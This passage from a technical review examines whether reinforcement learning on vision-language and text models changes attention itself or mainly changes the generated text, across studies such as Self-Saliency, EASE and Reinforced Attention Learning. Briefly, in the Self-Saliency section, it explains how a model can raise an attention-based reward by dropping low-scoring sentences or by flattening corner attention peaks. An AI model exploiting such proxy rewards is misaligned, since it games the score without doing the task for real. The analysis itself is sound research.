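- Train on an ordinary outcome reward. The mathematics does not say how large the internal changes will be. The claim that they are small fails if putting the new weights on the old text moves attention or hidden states about as much as putting the new text through the old weights.

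None of these comparisons can show that a small internal change is unimportant. To test that, researchers have to undo the change in the trained model and see whether the improvement in behaviour disappears, or copy the change into the original model and see whether the improvement appears.

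## Experiments that put attention into the reward

Researchers who reward a model for where it attends have mostly worked with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models divide an image into a grid of small patches and turn each patch into a token. Attention to a token is therefore attention to a place in the image, and a person or another program can judge whether that place is a sensible one to look at.

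Most of these experiments treat the attention reward as a plain number, which leaves out the pathwise term. They can therefore test the prediction that average attention will improve mainly through changes in the text.

### Rewarding attention to what the model describes

Berger and colleagues ran the fullest test, using their method, Self-Saliency. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on worked examples of visual reasoning. They then ran GRPO on about 8,000 questions, with eight responses to each.

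To score a response, the software splits it into sentences, and a small classifier keeps those that describe something visible, such as "there is a red car on the left". A separate grounding model, which finds objects from a verbal description, draws boxes around whatever the sentence mentions. The software then averages the attention that the sentence's tokens give to each patch, and computes

$$\phi = \frac{\text{average attention per patch inside the boxes}}{\text{attention on the most-attended patch in the image}}$$

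The saliency reward is the average of $\phi$ over the descriptive sentences. It uses only heads 28 and 31 in layer 22 of the 36-layer model. Berger and colleagues chose these heads because their saliency scores correlated best with correct answers in the original model.

The full reward adds 0.4 times the saliency reward to three other rewards with a weight of 1 each, one for format and two for accuracy. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the saliency reward determines almost all of the advantage on questions the model already answers reliably, despite its smaller weight. For example, if all eight responses are correct and well formatted, but four have a saliency reward of 0.2 and four have 0.3, their total rewards differ by only 0.04. Their advantages are still −1 and +1, the same as if half the answers had been right and half wrong.

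The model can raise this reward through its text alone by leaving out low-scoring sentences. If three descriptive sentences score 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.23, and dropping the third raises it to 0.3.

The text changed a lot after reinforcement learning. On 100 held-out questions, the average response fell from 230.0 to 149.6 tokens. The regions that the responses referred to grew from 0.533 to 0.566, apparently as a share of the image.

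Attention changed much less. In their fixed-text comparison on 200 chains of reasoning, Berger and colleagues measured the in-region share, the attention on the grounded regions divided by all attention to the image. This share was 0.462 for both versions in the two rewarded heads. Averaged over all heads in layer 22, it rose from 0.612 to 0.621 (p < 0.001).

Training updated the query and value matrices through low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a weight matrix, and used no KL penalty. Changing the queries can directly change attention, so frozen weights do not explain the lack of change in the two rewarded heads.

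If the region sizes are shares of the image, evenly spread attention would put about 0.55 of its weight on the grounded regions. The two rewarded heads put 0.46 there, so the rest of the image received more than its share of their attention both before and after training.

### What the comparison leaves open

The main evidence that training moved attention towards the regions under discussion is the small rise across layer 22, about 1.5% of the starting share. Given the p-value, the rise is unlikely to be chance variation between chains, but this doesn't show that the attention reward caused it.

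The comparison on fixed text is between the checkpoint before reinforcement learning and the finished model, so it combines the effect of the attention reward with any effect of ordinary GRPO on attention. Separating the two would require the same measurement from a model trained without the attention reward. Berger and colleagues trained such a model, No-Sal, using the same procedure with only the accuracy and format rewards, but they report only its benchmark scores and no attention figures.

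There is some reason to suspect that ordinary GRPO caused the rise. Attention in the two heads used in the reward did not change, so the rise must come from other heads in the layer, whose attention the reward did not measure. This is odd for a reward that works by steering attention. The rise could be a side effect of learning to answer better, or of learning to write sentences that are easier to ground. The No-Sal model could help separate these explanations.

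The same gap affects the text results, because ordinary GRPO might have shortened the responses too. Nothing in the accuracy rewards favours length. Berger and colleagues also trained a model from the same starting checkpoint with an earlier attention reward, and its average response length during training ranged from 162 to 247 tokens. Short responses are therefore not unique to Self-Saliency, but that run doesn't isolate the effect of ordinary GRPO either.

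A smaller concern is that, with the two models' chains pooled, the average could be 0.462 both times even if the rewarded heads had gained on the new text and lost on the old.

### Corners, borders and an unchanged share

Vision-language models tend to put a lot of attention on the edges of an image, whatever it shows. In the original Qwen3-VL-8B, the top-left patch received 6.64 times the attention that an even spread would give it. Berger and colleagues mapped the two rewarded heads before and after training and found that attention had moved out of the corners. This seems to conflict with the unchanged in-region share, because the boxes people drew around the relevant parts of images lie mostly nearer the centre.

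The two results are compatible because most of the attention that left the corners went to other border patches, and less went towards the centre. Moving attention between places outside the region does not change the in-region share.

Moving attention between patches outside the grounded region can change the reward, because $\phi$ divides by the attention on the most-attended patch. For example, if the region covers 50 of an image's 100 patches and receives 46% of the attention, its patches average 0.92% each. If the most-attended patch is in a corner outside the region and receives 8%, then $\phi$ = 0.92/8 = 0.115. If half of that patch's attention moves to border patches outside the region, the region still receives 46%, but the maximum falls to 4% and $\phi$ doubles to 0.23.

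This weakens the inference that the model raised its reward mainly by changing its text. In the fixed-text comparison, the in-region share did not rise in the rewarded heads. The comparison includes no values for $\phi$ itself, which may have risen on fixed text if the corner peaks became lower. In that case the update would have changed the rewarded heads' attention in a way the reward favours, without any gradient through the reward.

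The before-and-after maps can show whether that happened only if both were computed on the same text, and Berger and colleagues do not say that they were. If each model wrote its own responses, the difference in text could explain the change. Heads often attend to a particular patch when a word has little to do with the image, so a response with less filler might show weaker attention to the corners even with the old weights. Computing $\phi$ for both models on the existing 200 chains would resolve this.

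### Did the attention reward improve the answers?

Berger and colleagues tested the models on 25 benchmarks. Self-Saliency averaged 64.3, against 63.5 for No-Sal and 62.7 for the checkpoint before reinforcement learning. It scored higher than No-Sal on 16 benchmarks and lower on 9. The gains include a rise from 59.8 to 64.7 on SalBench, which tests whether a model detects visually obvious features. The losses include a fall from 34.2 to 31.2 on DailyClue, which tests reasoning from everyday visual clues. The error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, which could matter for a difference of 0.8 points.

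Three variants help to show where the gain might come from, if it is real:

- One variant replaces the maximum in the denominator of $\phi$ with the average over the whole image. The score then equals the in-region share divided by the region's share of the image area, so flattening a corner peak onto the border no longer helps. This variant averaged 63.2, slightly below No-Sal.
- Another keeps the maximum but always uses a fixed rectangle in the centre of the image as the region. Lowering the corner peaks still pays, and the average was 63.4.
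- The last takes its boxes from the question instead of the model's reasoning, and averaged 63.3.

Neither flattening the corners nor grounding the question was enough. The version that did better makes the target region depend on what the model writes, which gives the text the most influence over the score. This fits the idea that the reward works by selecting text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the variant with the average in the denominator also takes its regions from the model's reasoning and did not help.

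### Other attention rewards

The earlier attention reward comes from *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Its saliency map estimates how much each image patch contributed to the logit of each word in the answer, using value vectors as well as attention weights. The map includes only contributions that pass through the reasoning, where the answer attends to reasoning tokens that in turn attend to the image. The reward is the share of the map that falls inside a human-drawn box around the relevant part of the image.

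Gong and colleagues included a GRPO run without the saliency reward, a control missing from the Self-Saliency analysis. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the share inside the box was 23.7% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.3% after GRPO without the saliency reward, and 30.1% after GRPO with it. The saliency reward therefore added 4.8 percentage points.

But each model produced its own reasoning and answers, so the text was not held fixed. After supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning was long and repetitive, which Gong and colleagues suggest may dilute attention to the important regions. After training with the saliency reward, it was more concise. Text also affects the saliency map in more ways than it affects plain attention, because the map measures contributions to the logits of particular words. The same model would produce different maps for the answers "camera" and "there is no visible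 device", even with no change to its weights.

Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) used a much simpler target in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. Their reward measures how much the last layer attends to the non-white parts of a physics diagram. They trained Molmo 2 and Gemma 4 with and without this reward and compared the entropy of the attention map, which is lower when attention is concentrated on fewer patches. They too measured each model on its own responses.

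| Study and measure | Text | Before reinforcement learning | After ordinary rewards | After adding an attention reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues: in-region share, two rewarded heads | fixed | 0.462 | not reported | 0.462 |
| Berger and colleagues: in-region share, all heads in layer 22 | fixed | 0.612 | not reported | 0.621 |
| Gong and colleagues: share of saliency map inside the box | each model's own | 0.237 | 0.253 | 0.301 |
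| Lilienthal and colleagues: attention entropy, Molmo 2 | each model's own | 0.740 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Lilienthal and colleagues: attention entropy, Gemma 4 | each model's own | 0.615 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

None of the three studies both holds the text fixed and includes a control without the attention reward. The larger changes all come from measurements in which the text could change, which is weak evidence that the text accounts for most of the effect, because the studies also differ in their models, measures and rewards.

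The entropy figures are especially hard to interpret. Lilienthal and colleagues compute entropy from a cumulative map that combines attention from all the response's tokens. If one token attends only to the left of a diagram and the next only to the right, the combined map is spread over both sides even though each token's attention is perfectly concentrated. A response that mentions fewer things can therefore have lower entropy without any change in the model's weights. The reward formula also averages attention over the non-white pixels, so it gives no extra credit for focusing on a few of them.

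Their control experiments, which are more informative, replaced the mask of non-white pixels with a random mask, so that the reward favoured attention to arbitrary parts of the image. If the reward had worked by training Molmo 2 where to look, the random mask should have lowered accuracy. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 0.115 with the true mask, between 0.114 and 0.121 with four kinds of random mask, and 0.107 without any attention reward. On the main physics benchmark, adding the reward with the true mask changed accuracy from 0.085 to 0.097 for Molmo 2 and from 0.183 to 0.171 for Gemma 4. Both differences are within one standard deviation across runs.

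Lilienthal and colleagues also added random noise to the attention map before scoring it, and accuracy fell to between 0.048 and 0.066. They conclude that the benefit depends on the model's real attention. A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that noise makes the reward vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of the response, and so corrupts the advantages. All the noisy versions did much worse than training with no attention reward, so the experiment shows that a noisy reward does harm but gives little evidence about whether real attention helps.

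Attention can be useful in training even when no gradient passes through it. Cho, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, studied images that contain a lot of text, such as charts and financial reports. They found that in 35% of correct answers to reasoning questions about such images, the model had misread something while working out the answer. At the tokens where it misread, the model attended less to the image and spread that attention more widely. In correct responses, they therefore excluded tokens with this pattern, roughly a quarter of the total, from the training update. On the benchmark they built, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64.7% to 74.9%. Excluding random tokens instead gave 62.4%. Adding an attention reward to the selective version raised accuracy to 77.7%.

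The larger gain came from using attention to choose which words to reinforce. This method is still an ordinary policy gradient, with some log-probabilities multiplied by zero, and it could work entirely by changing what the model writes. Cho and colleagues report gains in accuracy and in how faithfully the reasoning reflects the image, but we can't tell from these gains whether attention on fixed text changed.

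### Losses that differentiate through attention

Other researchers add a loss on the attention weights themselves, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the output logits.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, present theirs as a policy gradient for attention. For each response token $t$, let $p^t_\theta$ be the attention that the last layer pays to all earlier tokens, averaged over its heads, and let $p^t_{\text{old}}$ be the same quantity under the weights that generated the response. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

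$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[A_t\, D(p^t_\theta \,\|\, p^t_{\text{old}})\big]$$

where $A_t$ is the response's advantage and $D$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. When a response did well, reducing the loss keeps attention close to the pattern that accompanied it. When a response did badly, reducing the loss moves attention away. The full method adds this to the usual loss on tokens.

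There is a catch in the gradient. Li and colleagues derive the following for the attention logit $u_i$ of an earlier token $i$, leaving out the superscript $t$:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial u_i} = p_i\Big(g_i - \sum_j p_j\, g_j\Big), \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2p_i}{p_i + p_i^{\text{old}}}$$

If the current and old attention are the same, the fraction is $2p_i/2p_i = 1$. Its logarithm is zero, so every $g_i$ is zero and the whole gradient vanishes, regardless of the advantage. The gradient of a KL penalty vanishes at its reference model for the same reason, because the divergence is at its minimum there.

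The two patterns are the same right after the model generates a batch of responses, because no update has happened yet. The attention loss therefore contributes nothing to the first update on each batch. If a run makes only one update per batch, as *DeepSeekMath* did, the loss never contributes anything, apart from rounding differences. Li and colleagues do not list the number of updates per batch among their hyperparameters, although it determines how much the loss can affect training.

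After the first update, the attention loss acts on whatever change the ordinary token loss has already caused. Suppose a head splits its attention 0.5 to 0.5 between two tokens, and the first update moves this to 0.55 and 0.45. The gradient of $D$ on the first token's logit is then about 0.012. If the advantage is +1, the next update pushes that logit down, back towards an even split, and if it is −1, the update pushes the logit further up. If the first update had moved attention to 0.45 and 0.55 instead, both pushes would be reversed.

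So the loss only slows or speeds up a change in attention that something else began, and it contains no information about where the model should attend. The advantages within a group sum to zero, so if attention has shifted equally on every response, the loss is roughly zero. The loss falls when attention shifts less on good responses than on bad ones.

An ordinary policy gradient avoids this problem because the model samples several texts for the same prompt and the rewards show which of them worked better. A standard transformer has exactly one attention pattern for a given text and set of weights, so it can't sample alternative patterns and compare their rewards.

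With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method nevertheless beat GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and six of seven video benchmarks. On V\*, which tests whether a model can find small details in large images, it scored 73.3 and GRPO scored 68.6. The gap is partly due to a weak baseline, since GRPO left the model worse than before any fine-tuning on six of the eight image benchmarks. The formula suggests that any benefit comes from regulating changes to attention rather than directing attention to the evidence. Li and colleagues report accuracy but not how attention changed, so their results don't test this.

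They also trained a version that answers directly, without writing out its reasoning, and it beat standard GRPO on five of the seven video benchmarks. They take this as a sign that the attention loss is powerful on its own. But the comparison doesn't include a GRPO model that also answers directly, so the gain could come from leaving out the reasoning.

The gradient no longer vanishes if the loss has an outside target. Li and colleagues also tried this, by training the model to match the attention of a larger model with 32 billion parameters. The two models attend differently from the start, so the gradient is nonzero at the first update. Adding attention matching to ordinary distillation, in which the smaller model imitates the larger one's output probabilities, improved results on seven of the eight image benchmarks.

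In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce EASE, which derives its attention target from boxes around the parts of the image that support the correct answer. Other AI models draw these boxes in advance. EASE turns them into a smooth target distribution over image patches and adds the KL divergence from the model's attention to that target as a loss. The loss applies only to responses that earned the reward, and uses attention averaged over heads in one layer about two-thirds of the way up the model. It compares only attention within the image, so it affects which parts of the image the model attends to, but not how much it attends to the image relative to the text.

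For a single head, the gradient of this loss on an attention logit is $p_i\big(\ln(p_i/q_i) - D_{\text{KL}}\big)$, where $q$ is the target. Suppose the head splits its attention evenly between a patch with the evidence and a background patch, and the target is 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient then pushes the evidence patch's logit up by 0.55, before multiplying by the loss's weight of 0.001. With the same even split, the loss in *Reinforced Attention Learning* would give a gradient of zero on the first update. The small weight in EASE matters less because the push towards the evidence has the same sign on every response that counts, whereas advantages change sign from one response to the next.

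Hu and colleagues compared EASE with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on three models. Average benchmark scores were 2.5 to 3.1 points higher with EASE. Attention to the evidence was also higher than in the base model and in a model trained with GRPO. However, they measured attention on each model's own responses, so the size of the change on fixed text is unknown, even though EASE's loss should produce one.

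They also tested whether the model's answers depend on its attention to the evidence. In the layer that the loss covers, they removed the response's attention to the evidence and spread it over the rest of the image. As a control, they removed an equal amount of attention from other patches. The DAPO model's accuracy was 74.8% without attention to the evidence and 77.6% in the control, a gap of 2.8 points. The EASE model's accuracy was 74.4% and 80.5%, a gap of 6.1 points, so its answers depended more on attention to the evidence. Part of the difference may arise because a model that attends more to the evidence has more attention removed.

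Another group, Berger and colleagues, got less favourable results when they retrained EASE on their own data. EASE beat DAPO by 2.5 points on natural images, close to the original claim, but DAPO had made the model slightly worse than its starting checkpoint, so some of the gain came from avoiding that decline. Across all 25 benchmarks, EASE averaged 62.9 and ordinary GRPO without an attention term averaged 63.5, so moving attention to the evidence does not reliably produce better answers than training on the answers alone.

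Controls with wrong attention targets give the clearest contrast between the two approaches. When Hu and colleagues put the target boxes in random places, the average over three benchmarks fell from 81.8 to 76.2, below the 79.6 that DAPO reached with no attention loss. When Lilienthal and colleagues randomized the mask in their attention reward, accuracy hardly changed. We would expect these results if a differentiable loss moves attention towards its target and a reward treated as a plain number mostly doesn't. But the contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and a random mask may be a milder error than a misplaced box.

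## Attention before and after training on ordinary rewards

Most reinforcement learning on language models rewards only a right answer or a completed task, so any change in attention is a side effect. The Self-Saliency experiment can't show how large this side effect is, because it has no attention figures for the run without the attention reward. Several other groups have measured attention before and after training on ordinary rewards, but only some gave both versions of the model the same text.

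### Both versions read the same text

The cleanest test comes from *Look at Where You Think* (2026), which uses Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model. Supervised fine-tuning first taught certain attention heads to favour the part of an image that holds the evidence for the answer. Two reinforcement-learning runs then started from that checkpoint. One used only an outcome reward, and the other also used an attention term with its own gradient. The researchers fed the same 82 correct responses through every checkpoint and scored how strongly the heads preferred the evidence. After 50 steps, the score went from 0.760 to 0.761 with the outcome reward alone, and to 0.860 with the attention term.

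The pattern was the same on text from another source, the original model's reasoning about V\* images. At 1,343 words naming objects in that text, the heads scored 0.844 before reinforcement learning, 0.842 after the outcome reward and 0.895 after the run with the attention term. An outcome reward can therefore leave attention on fixed text almost unchanged. But 50 steps is a short run, and these are only the heads that the supervised stage had trained, so other heads may have changed.

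The gradients may explain why the score hardly changed. In groups containing both right and wrong answers, the outcome gradient was more than ten times as large as the gradient of the attention term, so it was large enough to move the heads. But it was nearly at right angles to the direction that would raise the score, and its effect on the score was positive in some groups and negative in others. The attention term raised the score in all eight groups, so its small effects accumulated.

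Average attention can also stay nearly the same while behaviour changes a great deal. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a method called UMM-Reflection to train BAGEL, a model that both reads and generates images, to correct its own pictures. Given a request such as "three kites", the model generates an image, writes a critique and an editing instruction, and generates a revised image, for up to three rounds. A separate program scores the images, and each sequence of revisions gets a single advantage. The model repaired 20.6% of initially wrong images after supervised fine-tuning and 64.9% after 1,000 reinforcement-learning updates.

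Fan and colleagues replayed ten sequences, with 30 rounds in total, through the versions of BAGEL from before and after reinforcement learning. BAGEL represents an image with two sets of tokens, one for generating images and one for understanding them. For each version, the researchers mapped the attention that the critique and the instruction paid to these tokens. The two versions' maps had a median correlation of 0.98 over the generation tokens and above 0.99 over the understanding tokens. Training updated all 28 layers, so it could have changed attention. It kept the output layer frozen, so the changes that improved the model's instructions must have occurred in those 28 layers.

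Ten sequences is a small sample, and a correlation between average maps can miss a lot:

- The maps average over all 28 layers, so a few heads could change completely with little visible effect.
- Correlation ignores the total amount of attention. If every image token received 5% more, the correlation would be exactly 1.
- A few strong peaks can dominate it. Suppose a map has 1,024 patches, one of which receives 30 times as much attention as each of the others. Doubling the attention on 20 ordinary patches lowers the correlation only to 0.99, even if those patches contain the very error the model has to fix.

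A second measurement gives some information about amounts of attention. By the third round, the model has the original image and two revisions in its context. Of the attention from words in the critique to images, 48% went to the latest image before reinforcement learning and 45% after. For words in the instruction, the figure was 46% both times. Large shifts of attention between images are therefore unlikely, at least on average.

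Fan and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement comes from the text. They took 154 failing images, kept the image, the trained image generator and the random noise fixed, and changed only the instruction. Instructions from the model before reinforcement learning repaired 21.4% of the images, about the same as repeating the original request (20.5%). Instructions from the model after reinforcement learning repaired 48.4%. So a large part of the gain comes from what the model writes, as the original argument predicts. But to write a better instruction for the same image, the model must process that image differently, and the average attention maps don't show where this difference occurs.

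### A small shift towards the image

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO to act in four visual environments, including a grid of ice with holes to avoid (FrozenLake), a card-arithmetic game (EzPoints) and a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban). Success rates rose from 15.6% to 78.1% in FrozenLake, from 1.6% to 81.3% in EzPoints and from 13.5% to 80.4% in Sokoban. The model also improved by up to about 11 percentage points on simple questions about still images from these environments, such as how many holes a map contains.

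Relative attention per token is the average attention that one type of token receives divided by the average over all tokens. A value of 1 means that the type gets its proportional share. Over the 150 training steps, the value rose from 0.3397 to 0.3578 for image tokens and fell from 2.6979 to 2.6600 for text tokens.

These measurements come from a fixed test set, so every checkpoint received the same images and questions. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they also counted the answers that each checkpoint generated, but this probably matters little because the answers are very short. If every token is either image or text, the two values imply that image tokens made up 72.0% of the total before training and 72.1% after. The amount of text therefore barely changed, and most of the shift in attention must come from changes in the weights.

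By the same arithmetic, image tokens received about 24.5% of all attention before training and 25.8% after. This rise is consistent with the high correlations in BAGEL, which a uniform rise of this size would not lower. It is also consistent with the flat score in *Look at Where You Think*, because that score concerns which part of the image certain heads favour, not how much attention the whole image gets.

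To test whether the extra 1.3 percentage points helped, Zhang and colleagues added a constant to the attention logits of image tokens in the later half of the untrained model's layers. Accuracy on the still-image questions rose from 28.9% to 33.9% in FrozenLake, from 82.2% to 83.3% in EzPoints and from 25.0% to 27.9% in Sokoban. These gains amount to 9 more correct answers out of 180, 2 out of 180 and 4 out of 140. Adding the constant to text tokens instead lowered accuracy in all three.

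Paying more attention to the image can therefore improve the answers, but the intervention was much stronger than the change it was meant to imitate. Adding a constant $\lambda$ multiplies the ratio of image attention to text attention by $e^\lambda$. The shift during training corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.07 if it occurred in every layer, or roughly twice that if it occurred in only half of them. The smallest nonzero value Zhang and colleagues tried was 0.25. The constant still added 3.9 to 7.8 points in FrozenLake when they applied it to checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning run. We would expect a smaller gain if training had already obtained most of the available benefit by moving attention.

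The evidence linking the shift in attention to the agents' success is even weaker, because the intervention covered only questions about still images, not the games. Other parts of the model had also changed. In FrozenLake, the accuracy of a probe reading the number of holes from a middle layer rose from 80.6% to 91.7%, while that of a probe on the image encoder stayed between 65.6% and 68.9%. Better use of the image inside the language layers could have raised success rates even if the small shift in attention contributed little.

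### Each version reads its own text

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, found a similar shift across three published training recipes, all based on Qwen vision-language models. In each recipe, attention from reasoning tokens to image tokens was higher in the reinforcement-learning checkpoint than in the supervised checkpoint that preceded it. The increase appeared in the middle and late layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

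Here each model processed its own reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of the new text. A change in the text's content could easily produce this pattern. If a model refers to the diagram more often, its later layers may retrieve more from the image even with the old weights. A change in response length alone is not an obvious explanation, since it would probably affect early layers too.

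Li, Li and Zhou call their approach "Frankenstein-style" because they also built hybrid models, dividing the 28 layers into early, middle and late thirds and combining thirds from the two checkpoints. When the middle and late thirds came from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint, the hybrid beat the supervised model in all three recipes, by 3 to 5 points on questions that a model had to answer correctly both from an image and from a written description, and by 1 to 4 points on text-only mathematics. This suggests that those layers contain useful changes, but they are not the only layers that do. In one recipe, taking only the early third from that checkpoint gave larger gains, of 10 and 19 points.

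They then repeated reinforcement learning for one recipe with a third of the layers frozen:

| Training | Correct from both image and description | Text-only mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 21 | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning, all layers | 29 | 34 |
| Early third frozen | 31 | 36 |
| Middle third frozen | 29 | 38 |
| Late third frozen | 27 | 34 |

In Li, Li and Zhou's experiments, the model kept 6 of the 8 points gained on the image questions, and all 8 on text-only mathematics, when the late third of its layers was frozen. These results support a much weaker claim than their conclusion that the gains depend on updating the late layers. Results on standard benchmarks were mixed, and full reinforcement learning lowered one score from 18.4 to 14.1.

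Neither experiment shows that the extra attention to the image caused the improvement. Each hybrid swaps whole layers, including their feed-forward parts, and Li, Li and Zhou do not report attention in the hybrid or frozen models. Freezing a layer's weights does not freeze its attention, because the layers below it can still change its input.

The evidence in *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is harder to use. Their method rewards a model for answering correctly and for describing the image well enough to answer again from the description alone. They report that attention to the image rose by 10.2% in layer 6 and 9.2% in layer 20, and fell in layers 8 to 13. The two increases are peaks in a layer-by-layer profile, not an average, so their larger size doesn't show that attention changed more overall than Zhang and colleagues found.

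It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Li, Yu and colleagues say the differences are L2 distances, which can't be negative, yet they report decreases in some layers. They give the sample as 1,000 images in one sentence and 50 in another. They don't say whether both versions of the model read the same text, and the training rewards a new response format that starts with a description of the image. The model may attend differently to a given input after training, but a change in what it writes could also explain the result.

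### Driving agents that learned from scratch

Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences in simulated driving. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, they compared three agents with the same architecture, training data and random seed. They mention no pretrained starting point, so the agents apparently learned from scratch. Each agent receives a traffic scene as 280 tokens, ten of which mark the planned route.

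All three agents lost reward for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The first had no other reward terms and gave 7.1% of its attention to the route tokens. The second also earned reward for following the route and making progress, and it gave those tokens 33.5%. The third had all of these terms and others, including a penalty for near-collisions. It gave the route tokens 16.4% and gave somewhat more attention to other vehicles than the agent without that penalty (5.6% against 4.2%).

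None of these rewards includes a term for attention, so a reward for behaviour alone can evidently have a large effect on what a network learns to attend to. In several scenarios, the gap in attention to other vehicles was already there at the first step, when the agents had the same recorded second of traffic as input, so that gap must come from the weights. Later differences could also come partly from the driving, since each agent steers its own car and so encounters different scenes, much as each language model reads its own text.

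The comparison has weaknesses. The 7.1% figure comes from only 3 scenarios, compared with 50 for the other two agents. Benabdelouahad and colleagues trained one agent themselves and obtained the other two from another group. They measured attention in one training run per reward, so even with a shared random seed, we can't tell how much attention would vary between runs with the same reward. In 10 of the 26 scenarios suitable for comparing calm driving, the agent with the near-collision penalty did not attend more to other vehicles.

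### The reward or the starting point?

Attention changes little in pretrained language models and a lot in driving agents, which are not pretrained. Pretraining may not explain this difference, because the two cases differ in other ways too. The driving agents learned with Soft Actor-Critic, which trains a second network to predict future reward and improves the agent by differentiating through that prediction. This gives a direction in which to adjust each action, which is more informative than one advantage for a whole response. The driving networks are also far smaller, and their rewards arrive at every step.

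Pretraining could limit how much attention changes during fine-tuning in two ways. It could leave heads saturated, so that they receive little gradient, or already attending to roughly the right things, so that changing where they attend would not increase reward.

Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because both runs in *Look at Where You Think* began from the same checkpoint, and the heads' attention changed readily once the loss included an attention term. Other kinds of fine-tuning also change attention in pretrained heads. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares a language model before and after training on document relevance. Attention between documents and queries increased in layers 8 to 22, and attention to matching words mostly decreased from layer 11 onwards.

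The evidence better fits the other possibility, that the scalar reward and the pretrained start jointly explain the small shifts. An agent that starts with random attention and has to follow a route will do badly whenever it ignores the route, so the reward repeatedly pushes its attention in the same direction. A pretrained model that already finds the relevant object may fail for many unrelated reasons, such as an arithmetic slip or a misread question. The pushes on any particular head then vary from group to group and largely cancel, as they did in *Look at Where You Think*. A scalar reward can move attention a long way, but only if the model's current attention consistently lowers its reward.

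A direct test would be to damage a pretrained model's attention in a known way, for instance by training a few heads to favour the wrong part of an image, and then train the model on an ordinary outcome reward. If attention on fixed text recovered, the small shifts seen elsewhere would mostly reflect a good starting point. If accuracy recovered but attention did not, the model would have learned to work around the damaged heads, and the limits of the reward signal would look like a more important explanation for the small shifts. Repeating the test with supervised fine-tuning, at a matched learning rate and number of updates, would show whether the result is specific to policy gradients.

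### What remains unknown about text-only models

Nearly all of the language-model evidence so far comes from vision-language models, which may be a poor guide to text-only models. Developers usually attach an image encoder to a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, so attention to images may have more room to improve than attention between words. But a long text-only solution depends on retrieving results from earlier steps, and the image studies do not measure that kind of attention separately.

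*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) gives some direct evidence on text by examining attention heads that pick up cues pointing to a particular answer in multiple-choice questions. In two open model families, Tulu and OLMo, it compares the checkpoint after reinforcement learning with the preference-trained checkpoint just before it. The rate at which these heads attended to the letter of the suggested answer rose by 0.052 in Tulu and 0.064 in OLMo.

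These increases are not negligible, but the measure partly depends on which answer the model chooses. A model that follows the cue more often may attend to the letter it suggests because the model is about to write that letter. Total attention to the text of the cue rose by 0.024 in Tulu and fell by 0.009 in OLMo, so attention did not shift towards the cue in both families.

Other text-only studies measured which heads matter for a task, and some found substantial changes. In *PolyFact* (2026), the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B initially contained up to half of the heads most important for processing particular languages. That share fell to about 40% after supervised fine-tuning and about 20% after GRPO, the opposite of what we would expect if policy gradients always changed a model's internals less. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that GRPO left a small set of newly important heads in a Qwen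 mathematics model, which overlapped little with those from supervised fine-tuning. GRPO left many more in Llama-3.2, so the outcome may depend heavily on the original model.

Training can make a head more important without changing what it attends to, for example when a later layer starts to use its output. If a study lists only heads that score above some cutoff, small changes in score can also change which heads make the list. Parameter changes in the attention modules don't necessarily show a change in attention either, because these modules include the value and output matrices, which change what a head passes on without changing its attention weights. *MulDimIF* (2025) found the largest parameter changes after GRPO in the attention modules and inferred from this that training had refined the model's attention.

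Small averages could also hide the attention that matters most in text. For example, *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) traces part of reinforcement learning's effect in Qwen3 models to the few heads that attend strongly to an empty reasoning block. A fixed-text comparison for text-only models would therefore need to report attention from individual heads to specific earlier tokens, such as an intermediate result that a later step uses, as well as averages over the whole context.

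## How far the weights move

Comparing weights requires no text, so it avoids the problem of changing text. A researcher subtracts each weight in the old model from the corresponding weight in the new one. If policy-gradient training left attention mostly unchanged, we might expect the query and key matrices to change less than the other weight matrices.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares ten published models before and after training, covering seven training algorithms. It counts a weight as unchanged if the weight moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights were unchanged, which the paper summarizes as reinforcement learning changing 5% to 30% of a model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

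Four of the seven algorithms learn from a fixed set of better and worse responses, so they are not policy gradients in the sense used here. The best known of the four is direct preference optimization (DPO). Among models trained with policy gradients, 68.5% of the weights were unchanged in a DeepSeek mathematics model and 86.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for about 8,000 steps.

Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, except for the layer-normalization parameters, which hardly changed. The rank of the updates, meaning the number of independent directions in which a matrix changed, was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

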